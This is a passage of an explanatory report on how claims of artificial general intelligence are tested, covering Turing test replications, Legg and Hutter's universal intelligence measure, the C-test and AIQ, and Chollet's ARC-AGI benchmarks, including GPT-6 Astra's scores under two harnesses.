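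Without the persona, the undergraduates could tell both models from people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but are not as good at working out how to do so. The prompt also gave them a character who, much like Eugene Goostman, could be ignorant and informal without needing an explanation.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, but *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a perfect imitation should score no more than 50%. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the interrogators were detecting a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also seem more human than others, and that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had been told to play a 19-year-old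 who uses slang.

In the transcripts, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier test with one witness at a time, in which interrogators judged real people to be human only 66% of the time.

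Passing therefore shows that a model can hold a short typed conversation that ordinary people accept as human. This matters for fraud prevention, but it is weak evidence of AGI. The interrogators rarely asked for difficult reasoning, and nobody asked the models to learn a trade or finish a long project. Interrogators would probably have recognized an expert system as a machine if it had answered every question correctly.

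### Replications and a contrary result

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and extended the games from five minutes to 15, giving interrogators more time to question the two witnesses. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

When Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, only one interrogator in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for a human. They also ran 37 games between a man and a woman for comparison. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, so this does not refute the later results. But ELIZA, a far simpler program, fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators in almost a quarter of its games. The difference suggests that the choice of judges and the test conditions can matter as much as the machine.

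ChatGPT 5.2 did better in Finnish than *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) predicted. The paper expected the model to fail in the language, which has relatively little training data and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. The researchers had the model write its own role prompt from the instructions given to human players, and added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the model evidently did not need a researcher to write its persona.

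Passing as human was harder in speech, at least for the systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Listeners judged the best system to be human in 38% of English responses, compared with 87% for human speakers.

Even when a machine clearly passes, its text may be indistinguishable from human text, or the judges may have overlooked the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two cases. In its experiment, people saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a GPT model. They found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's. Yet GPT-5 did much better than people when it acted as the judge, and a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors was right 92.5% of the time. The answers therefore differed in detectable ways, many of which people missed. This result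 may not fully apply to Turing's game, because the answers were not live conversation.

### Proposed replacements

For decades, researchers have tried to repair or replace the Turing test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists many of their proposals and concludes that AGI still has no generally accepted empirical test. For GPT-6 Astra, the paper could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models on the imitation game and the Lovelace test.

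Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 to stop programmers from winning with tricks they had written themselves. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. To pass, a system must produce something, such as a story, that its designers cannot explain from its design and the knowledge they gave it. It must also be able to do so repeatedly, which rules out a lucky hardware fault. Weintraub's program would have failed because every reply it gave had a known cause. However, a system can be hard to explain without being creative. The engineers who train a large neural network often cannot trace how it produced even a dull sentence, so an opaque system has an advantage over a transparent one on this test.

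An average score on a human IQ test is weak evidence that a program has general intelligence, even though the tests appear to avoid both deception and fallible judges by using fixed answers and scores from large numbers of people. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that could only answer IQ questions. It recognised common types of question and applied a ready-made routine to each. For the series 2, 5, 8, 11, for example, such a program only has to detect that the difference is always 3. The program scored close to the human average on several published tests, though well below it on others.

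Psychologists can use an IQ test lasting about an hour to draw conclusions about abilities it does not directly test, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Nobody had shown that this is true of machines, and it was not true of Sanghi and Dowe's program. The test may therefore lack construct validity for the program even if it has it for people. Later tests based on theories of human ability try to reduce this problem by testing many abilities separately.

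In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test gives a gradual score, and a machine gains nothing by pretending to be human. But a thousand specialised programs could each take over one job without any of them being general. Nilsson was aware of this and argued for building a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Without that condition, the employment test measures how much of the economy machines can automate rather than how general any one machine is.

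Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a robot should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The coffee test requires perception and movement, which typed conversation leaves out, and the unfamiliar kitchen prevents the builders from programming every step in advance. But they could still train a robot on thousands of other kitchens until it passed the test, even if it could do little else. A system without a body fails however well it reasons, so the test doesn't suit definitions of AGI that exclude physical work, such as that of Morris and colleagues.

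In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as human students, and earns a degree. This test is harder to prepare for because the robot has to keep learning from teachers over several years, in subjects that its builders may not have anticipated. Taking classes in the same way as humans is essential because a language model whose training data already covered the course might pass the final exams without showing that it could learn from the teaching. The test is also slow, and developers would probably have replaced the system several times before it graduated.

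### Chess and the moving goalposts

Chess is the classic example of a task that people took as a sign of general intelligence until a machine mastered it. Temtsin and colleagues note that Turing described an early, chess-based version of the imitation game in 1948. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or even play another game. Hernández-Orallo thinks it fair to say that the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

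Chess then lost its special status. This is an example of what researchers call the "AI effect", in which people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine can do it without general intelligence. Many AI researchers see this as moving the goalposts, because if critics dismiss every task as soon as a machine can do it, no achievement could count as evidence of machine intelligence.

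But people may also have learned something about chess. A person who plays it well has usually had to learn, plan and concentrate, and can use those abilities elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without the same abilities, so observers who had assumed it would need them had good reason to stop using chess as evidence of general intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe's program gave psychologists the same reason to distrust a machine's IQ score.

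The second explanation is convincing when critics can name an ability that the test was supposed to reveal and show that the system lacks it. This was easy with Deep Blue but is harder with the language models that pass the Turing test, because they can do many other things. Still, critics doubted the test before these models passed it. Shieber cites the philosopher Ned Block's 1990 argument that the test is inadequate because it depends on fooling people, which ELIZA had shown to be easy in the 1960s. The charge of moving the goalposts is fairer against people who once cited failure at the imitation game as proof that machines could not think and now call success irrelevant.

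## Universal intelligence as a mathematical measure

Judges, IQ norms and paid jobs are all human standards. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), so that one scale could cover anything from a simple program to a machine far above the human level. They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed their common features into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Some people who deny that AGI has arrived still rely on this definition. Legg and Hutter then expressed each part of the definition mathematically.

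### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent can be a program or a person pressing keys, because the definition doesn't restrict how it works internally.

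*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives a small example. In each round, a robot sees a ball in one of three cells, chosen at random, and presses one of three buttons. If the button matches the cell, the robot earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, so its expected total is 1/3, while one that always presses the matching button earns the maximum of 1. A robot that has to discover the rule will usually score somewhere in between, and it has to learn quickly to score well because half the total reward is available in the first round.

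The agent's value in that environment, written V, is its expected total reward. This averages over all the ways the interaction could go, since both the agent and the environment may involve chance. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Otherwise an agent could collect unlimited reward in an endless game, and nobody could compare the totals.

For the "wide range", they take every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop can print them. An irregular string of the same length usually has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string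 itself will reproduce it. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves it. The complete formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its expected rewards across all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

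The weights express Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is using it. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want to reward this kind of judgement on average, even though it sometimes fails. They imagine a stranger who gives you $10 each time you answer "yes" but shoots you if you do so in the 13th round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "no" and survive, but only by luck. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

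The formula ranks systems in a plausible order. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to have a tiny weight. A basic learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher because it gains a little reward in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would require computations that no computer can carry out.

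Legg and Hutter could not say how people would score on the measure. They suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure to recognise AGI, since most definitions of AGI compare a system with people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the measure more loosely, as a hypothetical scale from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, and doesn't set exact scores for the stages before AIXI.

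### Three environments and two machines

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A short calculation shows how much can depend on this choice.

Suppose only three environments exist. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. On another, the second and third environments each take one more bit to describe.

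| Complexities | Weights | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 1, 3 and 4 bits | 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.4125 |

The generalist wins on the first machine with a score of 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. On the second machine, the weights add up to only 0.6875, and the specialist wins. A one-bit change in the description of two environments reversed the ranking, although neither agent changed.

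Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the reference machine, but they argued that the variation has a limit. Any reference machine can run a program that imitates another, so switching machines adds at most that program's length to K. A difference of 100 bits is small relative to a program of a million bits, but it can change a weight by a factor of 2^100 because the weights are powers of two. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machine was simple.

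*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. It describes an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward forever, then constructs weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that makes the right first move scores more than 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores less than 0.001, regardless of what else it can do. AIXI itself scores below 0.001 if the environment is designed to punish whatever first move AIXI would make. The paper also proves that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some choice of machine brings the score as close as one likes to the maximum.

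Leike and Hutter themselves call such machines unnatural, and a sensible tester would not choose one. However, it is hard to define a natural machine. One could require a machine that a standard computer can imitate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard computer. An earlier attempt to avoid that choice favoured machines that other machines can imitate with short programs. It failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

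In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) point out another reply, which is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. An extremely capable agent would then score well on any reference machine, since it would learn which traps to expect. However, they accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which include every agent built so far. A universal intelligence score therefore means little unless the reference machine is named, just as a weighted average of exam marks means little without the weights.

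### Other objections

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate the score. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can run many partial checks, and it would be a mistake to redefine randomness as whatever passes them. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it is little help to someone judging a claim about a particular system.

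Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found a further problem when they considered how to approximate the sum. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Nearly all the situations in which intelligence seems useful would share the remaining 5%, so a genius who was careless with trivial problems would score badly.

The definition also reduces every goal to the pursuit of a reward. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls it "debatable" whether intelligence requires goals. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without any goal would be impossible to observe and would have no practical consequences. They chose reward because it is the simplest way to convey a goal to an agent that may not understand language, and because people train animals this way. They concede that the arrangement is artificial, since human pleasure and pain arise inside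 the person rather than coming from the universe as rewards. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they liken to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, but they treat that system as part of the environment for convenience.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that needs a planet-sized computer scores the same as one that runs on a phone, if both take the same actions. Legg and Hutter defend this too. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent, as long as it worked in enough environments. Leike and Hutter show that such a table could come arbitrarily close to the top score by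 storing AIXI's first moves, because later rewards count for little in their version of the measure. Such an agent would have learned nothing, and whoever compiled the table would have solved the problems for it. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has a related objection, that developers can use training data to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

### The C-test

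José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the first usable test in this tradition, the C-test, in 1998, before the definition existed. The C stands for comprehension. The test consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, except that a program generates them and calculates their difficulty. To avoid the problem of computing K, the test uses Leonid Levin's variant, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For example, a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20. Because a long running time raises the total, a search for the program with the lowest total can stop.

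The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a sequence that goes backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. The designers accepted a series only if no rival pattern of similar complexity gave a different answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses the series a, b, b, c, c to illustrate what this rule excludes. The next letter is c if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, but d if every letter after the first appears twice. The rule also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

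People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The designers had planned to give the test to machines as well. Sanghi and Dowe's small program for answering IQ questions then led Hernández-Orallo and Dowe to conclude that the C-test had important limitations and might capture only part of intelligence. An examinee has to find a pattern but never has to explore or plan a series of actions. The calculations also required a lot of computing. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

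### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed an interactive test for people, animals, machines and, in principle, extraterrestrials. An examiner could stop it at any time and get a rough score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run. The difficulty would adapt to the examinee, so that very weak and very strong examinees didn't waste time on uninformative tasks. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had, and required environments to react promptly to the examinee's actions.

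The project to build the test ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) tested whether a prototype would give sensible results for examinees as different as a group of people and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. If the scale worked, the gap between their scores should have matched the obvious gap in intelligence.

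Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning in the project's experiments. The environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and reward and punishment moved through them along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness suspect that patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people. It is far more likely that the prototype measured something narrower than general intelligence than that people are no more intelligent than Q-learning.

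### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the 2007 formula. For their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, they generated random programs and used each one as an environment. A program that is one bit longer is half as likely to be generated, so the sampling already applies the formula's weights and the tester can just average the agent's rewards. They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random values. They discarded any program that took too long to respond. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

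Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as the researchers expected. From lowest to highest score, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter runs because it learned slowly. The results still held when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference machine, such as using more symbols. This is some evidence against the worst fears about reference machines, but they acknowledge that they tried only one basic design.

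Like the C-test and the anytime test, AIQ did not become a standard. One likely reason is that an AIQ score does not show how a system compares with people, since no people took the test. Another is that random programs poorly represent the work people want machines to do. Many of the longer programs, at around 30 symbols, looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness. They recognised that a reference machine resembling the real world would make the scores more useful, but thought it would be much harder to build.

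### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo revised the C-test in October 2026, using a reference machine of roughly that kind. In the new version, C-test ONE, the machine is a language model and its programs are instructions in plain English. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program for the series William I, William II, Henry I, although on a minimal computer no program would be much shorter than the list itself. An instruction counts as fewer bits if the model assigns its wording a higher probability given the start of the series. The length of the model's reasoning adds to the measured complexity, as running time did in the original.

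Another model generated 151 series, and 51 of them passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models, and success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Even for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate dropped below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest series reached 380. A weak model can therefore help set questions that are too hard for a much stronger one and estimate their difficulty before anyone has solved them. This may soon be impossible for tests that rely on human experts to write the questions.

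But the test loses the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted, since the difficulty of a series now depends on English and on mostly Western culture. The test also consists only of series and has no human baseline. Its results still depend on the reference machine. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached slightly harder series than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 before its fitted success rate fell to a third. With Phi-4, another small model, the order was reversed. Chance may explain the difference, since the two versions of the test contained only 51 and 38 series, but the order of the specialist and the generalist also reversed when two environments became one bit longer.

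## Measuring how efficiently a system learns with the ARC-AGI tests

A huge table of stored answers could score well on Legg and Hutter's measure without learning anything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a definition that gives such a table no credit. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence unless we know how much built-in knowledge and practice went into that skill.

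### Buying skill

Developers can give a program skill in two ways. They can write their own knowledge into it, as the builders of Deep Blue did, or train it on more data. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it encounters with a suitable action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would be nearly helpless in a situation unlike its examples.

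Chollet saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. The program also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to master new tasks. The definition has three main terms. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before starting a task. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while practising, counting only what is new to it. Generalization difficulty is how much the simplest solution to the practice problems must change to work on the test.

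For example, suppose a program has to label numbers as true or false, and its practice examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The simplest rule that fits is that only positive numbers are true. If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails, but a program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a preference for simple explanations, but Chollet points out that the shortest rule for the past may discard information that a system will need later.

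In simplified form, the formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The value of a task is how much the tester cares about it. Chollet expresses the three main terms as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. The full formula also averages over the ways training could go, and gives no credit for those in which the system never becomes good enough.

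The table applies the simplified formula to three invented programs that all reach the same skill at one task. Skill and value are both set to 1.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience is greater than 1 because it has to see the same information several times before learning it. The third program performs as well as the others but scores zero because the task contains nothing new for it.

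Nobody can calculate the full formula for a real system because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, an uncomputable quantity that Legg and Hutter also used. Chollet also gave up their aim of a universal scale, concluding that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. He concluded that a test of human-like intelligence should use tasks people can learn and knowledge people start with.

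### A grid puzzle

Chollet's paper introduced a test built on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids of coloured cells. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. Suppose that in the first example pair, the red shape starts above the blue one and moves down four rows to touch it. The rule "move the red shape down four rows" fits this pair but not the second, in which the red shape starts on the left and moves six columns to the right. "Move the red shape towards the blue one until they touch" fits both. In the test grid, the blue shape might be above the red one, at a distance that neither example used. The solver has to draw the whole answer, including choosing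 the size of the grid, and fails if a single cell is wrong.

People find this easy because they see a group of red cells as one object that keeps its shape when it moves and stops when it hits something. Chollet limited the puzzles to such ideas, which psychologists call core knowledge: objects and contact, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one should not help with another.

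*ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but two people are too few to establish how well the public would do.

### Prize competitions and a harder set of puzzles

The first ARC competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of operations its author had written by hand. Variations on this approach dominated for the next three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop.

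The foundation's first competition, in 2024, offered more than $1 million in prizes. The best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The team that scored 55.5% was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code, so first prize went to an entry that scored 53.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made progress where larger language models without such reasoning had not.

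ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version in March 2025. It kept the format but required more reasoning steps, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol in the grid stands for. More than 400 untrained people took part in the human study. A puzzle took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. A team from Nvidia won by solving 24% of the private puzzles for about $0.20 each, using a small model, test-time training and many artificially generated puzzles. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize, which had also gone unclaimed in 2024. ARC Prize (2025) described the year's main theme as "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate answer.

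Commercial models soon did much better. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But the foundation had come to suspect that leading models did well partly because they had practised on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of these, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though not that Google deliberately trained for the test. Either way, it undermined one of Chollet's original requirements, that nobody should be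 able to raise a score with unlimited training data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. In one game the player navigates a maze while avoiding guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

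The foundation tried to prevent the kind of practice that had weakened the earlier tests. It published only 25 of the games and made the 110 private ones harder and deliberately different. Its official ranking excludes scores on the public games. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for the prize competition.

For the human study, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some ordinary people can solve each one, as with ARC-AGI-2.

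The scoring system divides a human baseline by the number of actions a system takes on each level, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25% for the level and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Squaring penalizes systems that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. A system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which may offset a slower performance on another level but cannot make up for levels the system fails to complete.

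At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the foundation had switched to a more lenient baseline, the median of the players who completed each level. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above the average person's.

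The number of actions covers only part of what Chollet's formula divides by, because it measures the experience a player gains within the game but not the training a model received beforehand. The foundation relies on the games being new to make that training irrelevant. Private thinking also doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason before each move for as long as its settings and budget allow.

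People also see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive the grids as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, citing a harness that researchers at Duke University built with a few public games in mind. The harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, although the model still received the grid as text. But the harness let the model use code to analyse the grids, which may have helped with perception. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

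### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives each run's score and total cost, to the nearest $100, on the 55 games used for commercial models.

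| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

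The harness makes a large difference because the games require learning over hundreds of moves. OpenAI had explained the problem in July after examining GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within this limit.

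OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and condensed conversations that grew too long instead of cutting off the beginning. These changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter makes the same changes for Astra. With the adapter, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) across the runs in which it solved a game with both harnesses.

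The results at different effort levels suggest that preserved reasoning does not fully explain the improvement. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. Much of that increase may have come from condensing the history rather than losing part of it.

The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when each must decide for itself what to write down, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter's 99.9% is more informative for customers who can use those features. It is also more informative for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

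A harness can also contain the solution or useful hints, and then the score reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to software made for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter meets this condition, but the Duke harness doesn't. The broader question of whether to test a model or a whole system also arises in Google DeepMind's framework.

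With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra's notes show some of how it did this. It reduced each game to a shorthand of positions, rules and planned moves. One plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of different colours. This is some evidence that Astra was working out the rules rather than trying moves at random.

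The result is less impressive if efficiency includes money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt plus the $5 bonus for finishing. ARC Prize's comparison with the energy used by a human brain favours people far more strongly. In his paper, Chollet recognised computation and energy as other kinds of efficiency but left them out of the main definition.

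A larger uncertainty is how much Astra's training prepared it for this type of game. The Decoder raised the same question about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on them. Astra's low number of actions shows that it learned the private games quickly, but without a similar comparison, it is unclear how much relevant practice it had beforehand.

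### The 2026 prizes

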